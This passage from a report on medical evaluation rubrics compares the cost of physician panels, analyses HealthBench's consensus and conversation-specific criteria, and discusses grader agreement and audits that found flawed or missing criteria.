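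By this estimate, the longest list, with 148 items, would have a response rate about 20 points below that of the shortest, with 8. But individual surveys varied widely, and the one with 148 items kept 86% of its panellists while another with nine items kept 52%. Long lists may also be more common with broad topics or less committed panels, so shortening a list might raise the response rate by less than estimated. But a second-round response rate can miss people who gave up during the first round, so the true effect of a long list could be larger.

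This estimate doesn't extend to thousands of criteria, since 1,000 extra items would imply a fall of 140 percentage points. At 20 seconds per rating, a list of 5,000 criteria would take each panellist 28 hours per round, not counting the time to read the conversations the criteria belong to. Few physicians would finish the first round, and those who did might differ from other physicians in other ways.

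The organisers could instead split the 5,000 criteria into 50 lists of 100, each with its own panel of 20. One round would then take a panellist about 33 minutes. The total would still be around 560 physician-hours per round, and the organisers would have to fill 1,000 places. The panels could work at the same time, so the whole survey might still take only three or four months. But some panels would be stricter than others, so whether a criterion was accepted would depend partly on its list. Including a few identical criteria in every list would at least let the organisers measure those differences.

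### What a guideline committee costs

A guideline committee has more to do than a Delphi panel because it must choose clinical questions, review the evidence on each and write recommendations that doctors can follow. *Evolution in Procedures and Methods for Developing Practice Guidelines* (National Academies Press, 1992) gives some of the most detailed cost figures, which come from the first panels of the US Agency for Health Care Policy and Research. Chairs needed at least 25% of their working time, far more than the agency had expected. The literature reviews took up to nine months and cost between $22,000 and $235,000, depending mainly on the search strategy and the amount of literature. Tight deadlines raised the cost because some panels hired overqualified people to review studies and most relied on overnight couriers.

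Those dollars bought more than twice what they would today, and searching the literature has become much easier. Later totals are still high. *A cluster randomized controlled trial comparing three methods of disseminating practice guidelines* (2006) puts the cost of a national agency's guideline at up to $1 million, and *When is good, good enough?* (2015) gives direct costs of up to $200,000 in the United States. In DocCheck's undated article *Leitlinien die Würstchen der Medizin*, a guideline expert estimates that a new German guideline of the highest grade costs about €250,000. These totals may leave out much of the experts' time, because many panellists are volunteers.

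*A micro costing analysis of the development of a primary care intervention* (2021) estimates the cost of that time. The project was a small programme to encourage people with diabetes to have their eyes screened, and its development included interviews and a consensus process. Participants and staff spent 1,368 hours on it, worth €31,451, and direct expenses came to €9,034. The consensus process accounted for about €1,700 of those expenses, mostly for rooms, food and transcription. Research assistants worked 877 of the hours. Physicians' time was expensive, at €88 an hour for an ophthalmologist, but made up a small part of the total.

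Committees also take a long time. In *Over half of clinical practice guidelines use non-systematic methods to inform recommendations* (2021), a review of 50 guidelines, the average time from literature search to publication was 24 months, with a range of 2 to 204. Some specialty societies are faster. According to Hearing Review's *ENT society issues novel clinical practice guideline manual*, the American society of ear, nose and throat specialists used the procedure in its 2009 manual to complete five guidelines in five years, each within 12 months, when two to three years was usual. ENTtoday, a trade publication, later reported the society's own estimate as 18 months from conception to publication. Even so, the society's foundation, AAO-HNSF (2025), reported a backlog of eight new guidelines and five updates.

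*The Panel Subgroup (PSG) Method* (Ismaila, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that the American Society of Clinical Oncology introduced in 2017. The society divides a committee into groups of three to six people, who review the evidence on different questions and draft recommendations in parallel. The full committee then makes the final decisions. Nine guidelines produced this way took an average of 13 months, compared with 23 months for seven guidelines from undivided committees. Staff chose the method for each guideline, so the projects may have differed in other ways. Staff also reported spending more time on coordination, so the method may not reduce the total hours of work.

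Committees can also adapt guidelines that other organisations have published. *Using the GRADE‐ADOLOPMENT framework in developing the Philippine national screening guideline recommendations* (2024) describes a team that produced 23 recommendations this way in six months. Preparing the evidence summaries took three of those months, and finalising the recommendations took one.

### Savings from AI assistance

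AI could shorten the evidence review more easily than the panel's own work. *Human researchers are superior to large language models* (2025) compared people with six models on three tasks in a systematic review. The researchers needed about 84 hours, while Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro needed about 25 minutes, with good results on two tasks and average results on the third. Most of the other models did worse on at least one task. All six date from early 2025 and are well behind current models, so the gap in quality between people and models is probably smaller now.

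Time saved on individual tasks does not show how much sooner a guideline would be ready. In *Automation of Living Clinical Practice Guideline Development*, Altammami, Ares-Rufo and colleagues (2026) reviewed 47 studies, published up to the end of 2025, on finding evidence, extracting information, putting guidelines into machine-readable form and judging quality. None tested a complete automated process in a working guideline programme, and there was very little evidence on cost-effectiveness. A committee that saved 84 hours on a literature review would still have to wait for its members to read the results, meet and agree.

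AI tools may also be more lenient than people. Altammami and colleagues cite one study in which language models scored guideline quality an average of 12.5 percentage points higher than human reviewers did, and another in which the difference was 22 to 60 points. A developer who used a model to screen criteria before a panel saw them would need to check how many weak ones it let through.

### Which costs grow with the number of items

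Each added item takes more time to write, rate and check, but recruitment, software, the wait between rounds and any required ethics approval take about the same time and money for 20 items as for 100. For *Improving core outcome set development*, Gargon, Williamson and Young (2017) interviewed 32 people who had developed core outcome sets. Some had left patients out because ethics approval would have taken too much time and money.

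In the oncology guidelines, the number of questions seems to have little effect on a committee's calendar time. The two fastest took 10 months each and answered six and seven questions. Two others answered only two questions each but took 17 and 32 months. Sixteen guidelines are too few to establish a pattern, and one broad question can require more work than several narrow ones. Still, most of a committee's time seems to go to work that fewer questions would not remove.

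The work of reviewing evidence grows with the number of separate medical questions the items raise, and a large training set can raise thousands. *Methodology of the Updated and Expanded Australasian Bronchiolitis Guideline* (2025) describes a project that produced 41 recommendations in two years with one full-time research fellow and committee members whose time it did not pay for directly. At that rate, 5,000 recommendations would take one fellow about 240 years. Most rubric criteria need far less evidence than a national recommendation, but even a hundredth of the effort would take more than two years.

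Developers can save much of this time by taking medical facts from existing guidelines, as the Philippine team did, but no clinical guideline specifies which facts belong in the rubric for a particular conversation.

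## HealthBench: 34 shared criteria and tens of thousands written for single conversations

OpenAI needed that decision made for 5,000 conversations when it built HealthBench, released in May 2025. The project is a good test case because it combined 34 criteria meant for use in many conversations with tens of thousands more that individual physicians wrote, each for a single conversation.

The 262 physicians came from 60 countries and 26 specialties. *ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026), which compares HealthBench with its own Chinese benchmark, notes that language models generated most of HealthBench's conversations. Each conversation ends with a message from a user, who may be a patient or a health professional. The median conversation has 11 criteria, each worth between −10 and 10 points, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 checks whether an answer meets each one.

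Inspect Evals' *HealthBench*, the documentation for a version that the UK AI Security Institute maintains, divides the conversations into seven themes. The largest are global health (22% of conversations) and responding under uncertainty (21%), while emergency referrals make up 10%. About 39% of the criteria concern completeness and 33% accuracy. The rest concern awareness of context, clear communication and following instructions.

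### Where the two kinds of criteria come from

The project wrote the 34 consensus criteria in advance. According to *When Rubrics Fail*, a criterion was then attached to a conversation only if at least two-thirds of the clinicians who considered it agreed it was relevant. This threshold resembles that of a Delphi survey, but *When Rubrics Fail* doesn't mention repeated rounds of voting. The clinicians voted only on relevance, before there were any answers to grade.

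A conversation-specific criterion has a much simpler origin. A physician read one conversation and wrote down what a good answer to it should contain.

Ravichandran and colleagues give examples of both. In one conversation, a clinician reports that a patient with drug-resistant tuberculosis is getting worse quickly, with oxygen levels still dropping despite more supportive care. A consensus criterion worth 5 points requires the answer to refer the patient for emergency care early and clearly. The company's assistant suggested a drug regimen and close monitoring instead, so it earned no points for that criterion.

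The same criterion would suit, unchanged, the haemophilia patient whose bleeding would not stop. But the rubric for that patient also gives 8 points for recommending a specific dose of factor replacement, which supplies the clotting protein that people with haemophilia lack. This criterion would make no sense for the tuberculosis patient. It is also easy to mark. The assistant discussed factor replacement and its dosage but gave no figure, so it plainly failed.

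The consensus criteria leave more to the marker's judgement. Borgohain and Mariathas had three language models classify the requirements in them as factual, procedural or normative. By majority vote, the models classed about 70% as normative, meaning that they call for a judgement about what is good or appropriate. The models agreed only moderately with one another, so this percentage is rough.

Even a consensus criterion with a simple rule can be graded wrongly. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) describes one that an answer meets only if it asks no follow-up questions. Two model graders marked it as met for an answer made up entirely of follow-up questions. One of them wrote a correct explanation of why the answer failed before giving the wrong verdict. The negative wording probably caused the errors, and a wording problem in a shared criterion is repeated in every conversation that uses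 it.

### Reconciling the counts

Published totals for HealthBench appear to conflict. The usual figure is 48,562 criteria, but *When Rubrics Fail* reports 57,237, made up of 8,053 instances of consensus criteria and 49,184 conversation-specific criteria.

The figure of 48,562 most likely counts each distinct criterion once, however many conversations use it. Subtracting the 34 consensus criteria leaves 48,528 conversation-specific ones. These appear 49,184 times, so only about 650 appearances are repeats. The averages also support this reading, since the larger total works out to 11.4 criteria per conversation, close to the median of 11, whereas 48,562 would give 9.7.

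| | Consensus criteria | Conversation-specific criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct criteria | 34 | about 48,528 |
| Instances | 8,053 | 49,184 |
| Share of all instances | 14% | 86% |
| Instances per criterion | 237 | 1.01 |
| Physician grades for checking the grader | 60,896 | none |

Borgohain and Mariathas found that the 34 consensus criteria contain only 30 different texts, because three criteria share one wording and each of two other pairs shares its own. Counting by text would raise the average reuse to 268 instances per text.

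The consensus criteria also do not cover every conversation. OpenAI's HealthBench Consensus subset contains the 3,671 conversations with at least one positive consensus criterion, and these have about two each. The other 1,329 conversations, more than a quarter of the benchmark, rely almost entirely on criteria that individual physicians wrote.

### What an hour of physician time buys

If physicians spend an hour discussing one consensus criterion, that comes to about 15 seconds for each conversation that uses it, while an hour spent on a conversation-specific criterion applies to only one conversation.

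Reuse on this scale makes a full panel practical. A nine-member RAND/UCLA panel that meets for one day takes about 120 physician-hours. That is three and a half hours for each of the 34 consensus criteria, but less than a minute for each of their 8,053 instances. Three and a half hours would be excessive for a criterion used in only one conversation, and spending that long on every conversation-specific criterion would take more than 170,000 physician-hours.

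However, clinicians still have to decide where each reused consensus criterion belongs. If three clinicians spent 20 seconds each on every instance, the relevance votes would take about 134 hours, more than the panel itself. This estimate excludes the time to read the conversations and to consider criteria that the clinicians rejected. A developer who plans to save money with a short shared list should therefore budget for matching the list to the prompts as well as for writing it.

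Careful review of a consensus criterion also prevents more harm, since a mistake in one would affect an average of 237 conversations. But perfecting all 34 would still leave 86% of the criterion instances untouched, and some of those detect errors that shared criteria detect poorly. *When Rubrics Fail* inserted single clinical errors into answers to HealthBench questions and measured how often each criterion favoured the original answer. Ties counted as half, so a score of 0.5 means the criterion did not distinguish between the two answers. For wrong doses, consensus criteria scored 0.51, while conversation-specific criteria that mentioned the relevant drug scored 0.62. For treatments that contradicted the evidence, the two kinds scored about the same (0.67 and 0.68).

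The conversation-specific criteria had this advantage only when their authors had anticipated the error. When each of these criteria was paired with each inserted error, the criterion was relevant to the error in just 8% of pairings. Time spent writing them therefore produces precise checks on a few points but no protection against other errors.

The gap between 237 instances and one may also make the two kinds of criteria look more different than they are. Some of the criteria that Yang and colleagues condensed into their shared list applied the same principle, such as not inventing unsupported claims, in different words. Physicians had in effect written some general criteria many times for different patients. A developer could look for such repeats after a pilot batch and turn them into shared criteria before paying for the rest.

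### How long the writing took

Zheng and colleagues, Borgohain and Mariathas, Inspect Evals and *When Rubrics Fail* give no figure for the hours that went into HealthBench, though Zheng and colleagues do report authoring hours for their own benchmark.

The counts allow only a rough estimate of the writing time. The 262 physicians averaged 19 conversations and 188 conversation-specific criteria each. If a criterion took two minutes, including a share of the time spent reading the conversation, the writing took about 1,600 physician-hours, or six per physician. At ten minutes per criterion, it took about 8,200 hours, or 31 per physician. Either total would fit easily into the project's 11 months, so the project's length doesn't show which is closer.

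### The 60,896 physician grades

Because a model marks the answers, OpenAI had physicians mark a large set of them too, to check whether the model marks as a physician would. Each case pairs one answer to one conversation with one criterion, and the physician records only whether the answer meets the criterion. In total, 186 of the 262 physicians made 60,896 judgements on 29,511 cases, or about 870 cases per consensus criterion.

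All of these cases use consensus criteria, so the grades don't directly measure how well physicians agree with one another, or with a model, on the conversation-specific criteria that make up 86% of the benchmark.

The usual measure of agreement is macro F1, which scores a grader's accuracy on "met" and "not met" cases separately and averages the two, so a grader can't do well just by being generous. Physicians marked 77% of the judgements as met, so a grader that marked everything as met would be right 77% of the time but would have a macro F1 of only about 0.44.

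GPT-4.1 scored 0.709, and Borgohain and Mariathas note that it agreed with physicians about as well as physicians agreed with each other. *MeditronFO* (2026), a study of a method for training clinical models, repeated the check with Gemma-4-31B, an open-weight model from Google, which scored 0.698, compared with 0.672 for a physician judged against the other physicians on the same case. The models did well, but the standard is low. In 94% of cases only two physicians gave marks, so when they disagreed there was no majority to show which was right.

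Two graders that pass this kind of check can still produce different benchmark results. In *MeditronFO*, an OpenAI model scored 6.4 points lower on the Consensus subset than in OpenAI's own evaluation, because the new grader was stricter on those criteria. Inspect Evals reports a larger change from using GPT-4o-mini as the grader on 250 conversations. Three models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had error rates of 19% to 22% on the Consensus subset, compared with published rates of 8% to 12%. Their scores on the full benchmark differed from the published ones by only two to five points, but in a separate run another OpenAI model, o3, scored about ten points below its published full-benchmark result.

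*When Rubrics Fail* compares the two kinds of criteria more directly by having three models mark the same answers against both. The table shows how often each pair of models gave the same mark, with kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, in brackets.

| Pair of model graders | Consensus criteria | Conversation-specific criteria |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70.7% (0.31) | 87.6% (0.75) |
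| GPT-4.1 and GLM 5.2 | 80.4% (0.44) | 87.9% (0.76) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and GLM 5.2 | 82.1% (0.61) | 91.1% (0.82) |

Every pair of models agreed more often on the criteria that a single physician wrote, as one would expect if general criteria depend more on the grader's judgement. This is encouraging for developers who train on conversation-specific criteria, but it is weaker evidence than agreement among physicians would be, because models can agree on a wrong answer, as they did on the follow-up questions.

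### Where physicians disagree

To find out why physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases, Borgohain and Mariathas started with the marks themselves. Their main model treats each mark as a sum:

$$y = \mu + u_{\text{physician}} + v_{\text{criterion}} + e$$

Here $y$ is 1 if the physician marked the criterion as met and 0 otherwise, and $\mu$ is the overall average, about 0.76. The term $u$ reflects the physician's general leniency, $v$ reflects how easy the criterion is to meet, and $e$ is the remainder. They then estimated how much each term contributes to the variance of the marks.

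| Source | Variance | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Physician | 0.0043 | 2.4% |
| Criterion | 0.0286 | 15.8% |
| Everything else | 0.1477 | 81.8% |

If we take the square roots of these numbers, a typical criterion's pass rate is about 17 percentage points above or below average, while a typical physician's is about 7 points above or below. Few physicians are exceptionally strict or generous, and they have little effect on the disagreement rate. It fell by only 0.06 percentage points when Borgohain and Mariathas removed the marks of seven outliers.

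The unexplained 81.8% of the variance includes real differences between answers that meet a criterion and answers that do not, as well as disagreement, because Borgohain and Mariathas's model has no term for the individual answer. They nevertheless equate the 81.8% with inconsistent judgement.

The published figures are enough to estimate the split. If a proportion $q$ of physicians would mark a given case as met, the variance of their marks is $q(1-q)$, and two physicians chosen at random disagree with probability $2q(1-q)$. The variance due to disagreement is therefore half the disagreement rate. With a rate of about 0.22, it is 0.11, or 61% of the total variance of 0.181. Leniency accounts for about 2 of those 61 percentage points. The remaining 58 or 59 come from physicians who judged the same answer differently for reasons other than general strictness. Differences between answers account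 for about 23% of the total. Disagreement is still the largest component, but well short of 82%.

Borgohain and Mariathas found that the criterion explained only 3.6% to 6.9% of the variance in disagreement itself. However, a small share of the variance in a yes-or-no outcome can go with a sizeable difference in rates. For whether a case split the physicians at all, the estimated share was 3.9%, which implies that a typical criterion's disagreement rate is about 8 percentage points above or below the average of 23%. Some criteria would then split physicians in about 15% of cases and others in about 31%.

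The themes vary to a similar degree, from 19.2% disagreement on responding under uncertainty to 30.0% on seeking context. So the choice of criteria affects how often physicians disagree, but it poorly predicts whether they will disagree on a particular answer. It is harder to know whether rewriting a criterion would reduce disagreement, because the criteria differ in subject as well as wording. An automated rewriting procedure in *Agreement Without Alignment* had no detectable effect on HealthBench, but it changed only five of the 34 criteria, which covered 15% of the items tested.

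### Missing information

The largest difference Borgohain and Mariathas found between types of conversation involved missing information. For 711 conversations, physicians had separately recorded whether the situation was uncertain and whether more information could resolve it. For example, if a user asks about chest pain without giving their age or saying how long it has lasted, a few questions could reduce the uncertainty, but asking the user questions can't resolve mixed evidence on a treatment.

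| Uncertainty in the conversation | Cases | Physicians disagreed | Odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,730 | 13.2% | 1 (reference) |
| Only the kind that more information cannot resolve | 2,376 | 13.4% | 1.01 (0.82–1.25) |
| At least some that more information could resolve | 3,420 | 28.0% | 2.55 (2.13–3.06) |

The odds of disagreement are the share of cases where physicians disagree divided by the share where they agree. The odds are 0.39 (0.28/0.72) when information is missing and 0.15 when there is no uncertainty, a ratio of 2.55. In a separate set of 3,230 cases, physicians also disagreed more often when a conversation gave too little context (35.3% against 25.8%).

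Medical uncertainty made no difference to how much physicians agreed, which is surprising because RAND/UCLA panels disagree most where the evidence is weakest. Those panels judge whether a treatment is right, whereas a HealthBench marker judges whether an answer meets a criterion. Two physicians with opposite views of a treatment can therefore still agree that an answer described the evidence as mixed. When the user has left out important facts, though, each physician may imagine a different patient, and an answer that suits one patient may not suit the other.

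This explanation is plausible but untested, and the comparison has weaknesses. Different consensus criteria may apply to the three groups of conversations, and the analysis does not appear to adjust for that. The 8,526 cases probably all come from the theme of responding under uncertainty, because their average disagreement rate of 19.2% is exactly the rate for that theme.

If the result holds more widely, a developer could reduce disagreement by adding details to vague prompts. In this sample, the overall disagreement rate would fall from 19% to 13% if conversations with missing information had the same rate as the others. But real users often leave out important facts, and a model has to learn to ask for them. A training set with only complete descriptions would be easier to mark but would teach this skill less well.

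### Disagreement is hard to predict

A cheaper plan would be to adjudicate only the cases on which physicians are likely to disagree. Borgohain and Mariathas tried to predict these cases from simple features such as the length of the answer and the wording of the criterion. Their predictions scored 0.58 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Predictions from numerical representations of the full text scored 0.485, no better than chance. Those representations came from a general-purpose model, and a current language model that reasoned about each case might do better.

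None of the 300 possible pairs of medical specialties differed significantly in disagreement, and physicians did not seem to disagree less within their own field. The second result is weak because Borgohain and Mariathas had to infer each physician's specialty from the conversations that physician had marked.

Disagreement did depend on how good the answers were. Physicians disagreed in only 1.9% of cases where the answers had nearly unanimous approval, compared with 38.5% in the group with the lowest pass rates. Part of this difference is automatic, since unanimous approval leaves no room for disagreement. A smaller effect remained when Borgohain and Mariathas reduced the overlap between the measures of approval and disagreement. Disagreement could be a particular problem in training, because the criteria that separate a model's answers are likely to involve many borderline answers.

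No physician marked the same case twice, so nobody knows how often the physicians would have disagreed with themselves. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists who re-examined breast biopsies with atypical cells repeated their own diagnosis only 53% of the time. If HealthBench's physicians were anywhere near as inconsistent, much of the disagreement would be due to chance. More marks per case could average that out, but better criteria could not remove it.

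### Endorsing a criterion and marking an answer

The 22.5% disagreement rate shows that physicians can grade a criterion differently even when it was jointly endorsed. HealthBench can't show whether endorsement improves agreement, because it has no comparable physician grades for criteria that only one physician had approved.

*JHealthBench-L* (Hisada, Orimo and colleagues, 2026) provides a closer test. It adapted 79 HealthBench conversations, with 1,022 criteria, to Japanese medicine. For each conversation, two physicians who had not worked on it independently reviewed the criteria and, in the same sitting, graded one model's answer against them. Both approved 93.6% of the criteria without change, but they gave the same grade on only 75.6% of the 911 items both graded.

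Unsuitable criteria cannot explain most of that difference. The physicians disagreed on about 222 marks, but only 65 criteria had drawn an objection from either physician. Even if the physicians had disagreed on all 65, about 157 disagreements would have involved criteria that both had just approved.

Hisada and colleagues used whole rubrics, so their figures also give a first indication of how much physicians agree beyond the consensus criteria. Their raw agreement is almost the same as HealthBench's, where physicians were unanimous in 77.5% of cases. However, HealthBench's physicians marked most criteria as met, so they would often have agreed by chance. If each HealthBench case is treated as having two markers, kappa is about 0.37, compared with 0.51 in the Japanese study. This fits the evidence from model graders that conversation-specific criteria are easier to mark consistently, but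 it is far from conclusive because the Japanese study did not separate the two kinds of criteria and used different physicians, conversations and answers.

The emergency criteria suggest why physicians can endorse the same criterion but disagree about whether an answer meets it. Every physician on a panel could support the requirement to refer the tuberculosis patient "early and clearly" and still disagree about whether an answer that mentions intensive care in its fourth sentence does so. The rubric for the haemophilia patient instead requires the answer to tell the user within the first one or two sentences to call for help. That wording leaves much less room for disagreement, regardless of how many physicians approved it.

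A developer who needs criteria that are easy to mark should therefore test them on answers, which would cost far less than a panel. If two physicians each marked one answer per criterion for 1,000 randomly chosen conversation-specific criteria, at two minutes per mark including reading, they would need about 67 physician-hours in total. They would then know the disagreement rate to within about three percentage points.

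## What audits found in HealthBench's criteria

Such a test shows whether physicians can apply a criterion consistently, but not whether the criterion is correct or whether the rubric covers the errors that matter. Three studies published between September and November 2026 provide evidence on those questions. In one, researchers planted errors in answers to see whether the scores fell. In another, physicians reviewed criteria as part of adapting them for Japan. In the third, researchers used the criteria to grade Google's search summaries.

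### Errors planted in answers

For *When Rubrics Fail*, University of Oxford researchers had a language model insert errors into answers that OpenAI's o3 had given to 500 HealthBench questions. The errors came from a list of 13 types that earlier research had found in medical chatbots. A program and another model checked every altered answer, which left 1,921 pairs of original and altered answers.

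Twelve reviewers, five of them doctors, read a sample of 117 pairs from this set and two parallel ones, with two reviewers per pair. In 80% of their verdicts, they judged that the error could change the patient's diagnosis or management. For example, in one answer about a child's ear infection, the suggested painkiller had been changed to aspirin, which can cause Reye's syndrome, a rare but dangerous illness, in children.

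GPT-4.1 graded each answer with and without an error, using HealthBench's own rubric. The version with the error scored lower in only 31% of pairs, the same in 58% and higher in 11%. A few of the higher scores may be legitimate, for instance if a rubric rewards urgent advice and the error exaggerated the urgency. But inconsistent grading probably explains many of them, since 13% of pairs changed outcome when the researchers repeated the grading. If chance lowers scores as often as it raises them, the rubrics detected about 20% of the errors.

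The table leaves out failure to ask for information, which had only six pairs. The fifth column shows how often three language models judged that the rubric had no conversation-specific criterion about the altered content. The last column is based on just 18 verdicts per error type.

| Error | Score fell | No change | Score rose | No relevant specific criterion | Verdicts that it could change care |
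|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice to wait when care is urgent | 73% | 24% | 4% | 24% | 100% |
| Treatment that contradicts the evidence | 61% | 34% | 6% | 45% | 94% |
| Treatment unsafe for this patient | 57% | 39% | 5% | 47% | 94% |
| Needless urgency | 47% | 42% | 12% | 47% | 72% |
| Missing step or safeguard | 34% | 56% | 11% | 35% | 94% |
| Wrong diagnosis | 31% | 56% | 13% | 41% | 78% |
| Overgeneralisation | 20% | 70% | 10% | 64% | 67% |
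| Wrong dose | 20% | 69% | 12% | 72% | 100% |
| Unsupported extra diagnosis | 19% | 67% | 14% | 80% | 72% |
| Invented evidence | 19% | 66% | 16% | 95% | 50% |
| Overconfidence | 18% | 73% | 10% | 79% | 67% |
| Wrong threshold | 16% | 72% | 12% | 88% | 100% |

The rubrics rarely penalized some of the most serious errors, which were wrong doses and thresholds (numbers that decide whether to act, such as a blood pressure target). Every reviewer thought the errors of this kind that they saw could change care. Judging by the fifth column, this gap may be because a physician who reads a conversation can usually tell whether the patient needs urgent care, but can't foresee every figure that an answer might get wrong.

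Writing more criteria doesn't solve this by itself. Longer HealthBench rubrics produced fewer ties between the original and altered answers, but the broken ties went to the altered answer nearly as often as to the original.

### What each kind of criterion can miss

Suppose an answer to the warfarin patient from the first section advises against ibuprofen, lists the emergency signs and recommends 2 grams of paracetamol every four hours. That is three times the usual daily maximum and could severely damage the patient's liver. The answer would still earn all 20 points, because the physician's criteria require paracetamol but don't mention the dose. A shared criterion such as "all recommended doses are safe" could catch the mistake if the grader identified the dose as too high without being given the limit. A specific criterion stating the maximum dose would catch it more reliably, but only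 if the physician had thought to write one.

In the Oxford results, specific criteria scored 0.64 on a wrong threshold and shared criteria scored 0.50, where 0.5 means no ability to tell the two answers apart. On advice to wait when care was urgent, specific criteria scored 0.73 and shared criteria 0.59. Shared criteria did slightly better on needless urgency (0.65 against 0.60), though that difference could be chance.

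Across all errors, relevant specific criteria scored 0.61, shared criteria 0.54 and irrelevant specific criteria 0.51. Since only 8% of the specific criteria were relevant to a given error, a specific criterion picked at random would score about 0.52, slightly worse than a shared one.

A separate experiment in *When Rubrics Fail* shows how much the grader's knowledge matters. It used 490 medical questions, each with one correct and one false answer. The researchers wrote 12 general criteria for all the questions, and language models with access to the source material wrote about 29 specific ones for each question. The researchers rated each question's difficulty by how many of three strong models had failed to spot the false answer.

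| Grader | Criteria | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B (a small model) | General | 0.76 | 0.66 | 0.40 |
| Qwen3-14B | Specific | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| GPT-4.1 | General | 0.93 | 0.86 | 0.64 |
| GPT-4.1 | Specific | 0.91 | 0.80 | 0.79 |

With general criteria, the small model rated the false answer higher on most of the hard questions where it rated the two answers differently. Specific criteria largely made up for its gaps in knowledge. On easy and medium questions, GPT-4.1 did at least as well with general criteria as with specific ones, and it needed the specific ones only when the error was hard to spot. GPT-4.1 dates from April 2025, so a current grader may need fewer facts spelled out in the criteria.

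The researchers also tried turning their 13 error descriptions into shared criteria, each worth −7 points. Adding these to a training set would cost very little. The criterion for invented evidence flagged 91% of the answers that contained it. But when the researchers replaced 30 invented studies with real ones published after 2024, GPT-4.1 still flagged 29 of the 30. A model trained with that criterion could learn not to cite recent research. The criteria for wrong doses and wrong thresholds flagged only 31% and 17% of the answers with those errors.

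The Oxford study measured which errors HealthBench's rubrics overlooked. Nobody checked whether the criteria were medically correct, so the study does not provide an error rate for them. The 500 questions had the same mix of shared and specific criteria as the full benchmark, but models devised the errors, and physicians may find the errors that chatbots make on their own easier or harder to anticipate. The rubrics also detected more of the errors in answers from a weaker medical model, partly because those answers were shorter.

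### Mistakes in the criteria themselves

Hisada and colleagues came closer to checking the criteria with their Japanese adaptation of 79 conversations and 1,022 criteria. A language model translated each rubric and proposed changes, a specialist chose between the versions or rewrote them, and two physicians then reviewed the result. The research team, led by its physician members, settled any objections.

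The reviewers flagged 67 items. Hisada and colleagues attribute about a third of these to HealthBench's original criteria, about 18 to the model's proposed changes and about five to translation. They give examples of several kinds of fault in the original criteria.

| User's question | Fault in the original rubric | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Whether to call an air ambulance for a patient with severe chest pain | An answer loses 8 points for explaining what to do as the emergency services arrive | Changed to +8 |
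| Whether to do squats every day | A negative criterion breaks off mid-sentence: "Uses heavily technical terms like." | Sentence completed |
| Leg cramps | Two criteria reward advice to seek care, and two more penalise its absence | Penalties deleted |
| Tiredness while breastfeeding and taking the antidepressant sertraline | An answer gains 7 points for suggesting a split or skipped dose, and loses 10 for the same advice if it doesn't mention consulting the psychiatrist | Both made negative |
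| Leg cramps | An answer loses 7 points for suggesting cold, on evidence that a reviewer questioned | Kept, with a note |

The first three faults are slips that a careful second reader would probably catch, often without medical expertise, but they could still do real damage in training. The chest pain criterion would teach a model to leave out useful emergency instructions. The duplicated leg cramp criteria give one piece of advice roughly double weight, because an answer that omits it fails to earn 9 points and also has 9 deducted.

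The last fault is a difference of medical opinion, which a second reader can point out but may not be able to settle. Anyone can see that the sertraline rubric's criteria conflict, but it takes a physician to decide that patients shouldn't skip doses on their own because of the risk of withdrawal and relapse. The same rubric rewarded using caffeine against drowsiness and penalised increasing caffeine while breastfeeding. The physicians reconciled these two criteria by adding a limit of about 200 to 300 milligrams a day.

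Hisada and colleagues attribute contradictions like these to HealthBench merging several physicians' criteria for a conversation into one rubric without reconciling them. If they are right, one physician writing the whole rubric might have avoided the conflict, and adding authors brings in more expertise only if someone reads the combined criteria.

### The cancer-screening case

In another conversation, a 50-year-old with no family history of cancer asks which screenings to have. One original criterion gives 7 points for listing checks for other conditions, including blood pressure, diabetes, hearing and vision. Another gives 7 points for general lifestyle advice. Four other criteria in the rubric penalise an answer for straying from the question.

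A model can't earn full marks here, because the content that earns those 14 points also triggers penalties. What the model learns depends on the size of the penalties, which Hisada and colleagues do not report. If they totaled 5 points, adding the content would gain the model 9 points, and it would learn to give long lists. If they totaled 20, the model would lose 6 points by adding the content and would learn to leave it out. Either way, the point values would determine what the model learns, rather than any physician's decision about what this patient needs.

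The reviewer rewrote both criteria to reward safety advice that stays within the scope of the question. One now requires the answer to explain that symptoms such as blood in the stool require a medical visit instead of screening. The other rewards advice to repeat a negative stool test every year and follow a positive one with a colonoscopy.

A second reader could easily spot the contradiction. Choosing which side to keep is harder, since many family doctors would want a 50-year-old to hear about blood pressure. The reviewer's solution is sensible, but another physician could reasonably have deleted the penalties instead.

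### Why there is no overall error rate

A third of 67 is about 22, or 2% of the 1,020 criteria that both physicians reviewed. That figure can't be applied to all of HealthBench because, as Hisada and colleagues say, their conversations are not a probability sample. They included only questions from patients and the public, and chose them partly by how much adaptation each was likely to need.

The figure could also be too low. The reviewers saw the criteria only after a specialist had corrected some of them, and the plan allowed each reviewer 15 minutes per conversation to check about 13 criteria and grade an answer. When two language models compared the translated and final criteria, they consistently classed 58 changes (6%) as general improvements unrelated to Japan. Counting another 104 on which they were divided would bring the total to 16%, though an improvement doesn't always mean the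 original was wrong.

A further 335 criteria changed because medical practice or services differ in Japan. One rubric gave 9 points for telling a user with chest pain to call Brazil's emergency numbers. Eighteen models gave 54 answers to the Japanese version of the question. None met that criterion, but 48 met a version with Japan's number. The original criterion is correct for a user in Brazil, but it could teach a model the wrong number if a developer reused it elsewhere.

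The adaptation barely changed the ranking of the 18 models, so a benchmark can rank models roughly correctly even when many of its criteria are unsuitable. This is less reassuring for training, where each unsuitable criterion can teach a model the wrong behavior.

### Google's AI Overviews

In *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) entered HealthBench questions into Google and graded its AI Overviews, the summaries above the search results. GPT-4.1 graded 3,474 summaries, applying conversation-specific criteria 35,028 times and consensus criteria 6,152 times.

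On accuracy and completeness, the summaries met 91% of the consensus criteria but only 43% of the specific ones, so scores depend heavily on the mix of the two. In rubrics with two or three criteria, 57% of the accuracy and completeness criteria were consensus criteria, and the summaries earned 77% of the available points. In rubrics with at least eight criteria, only 9% were consensus criteria, and the summaries earned 36% of the points.

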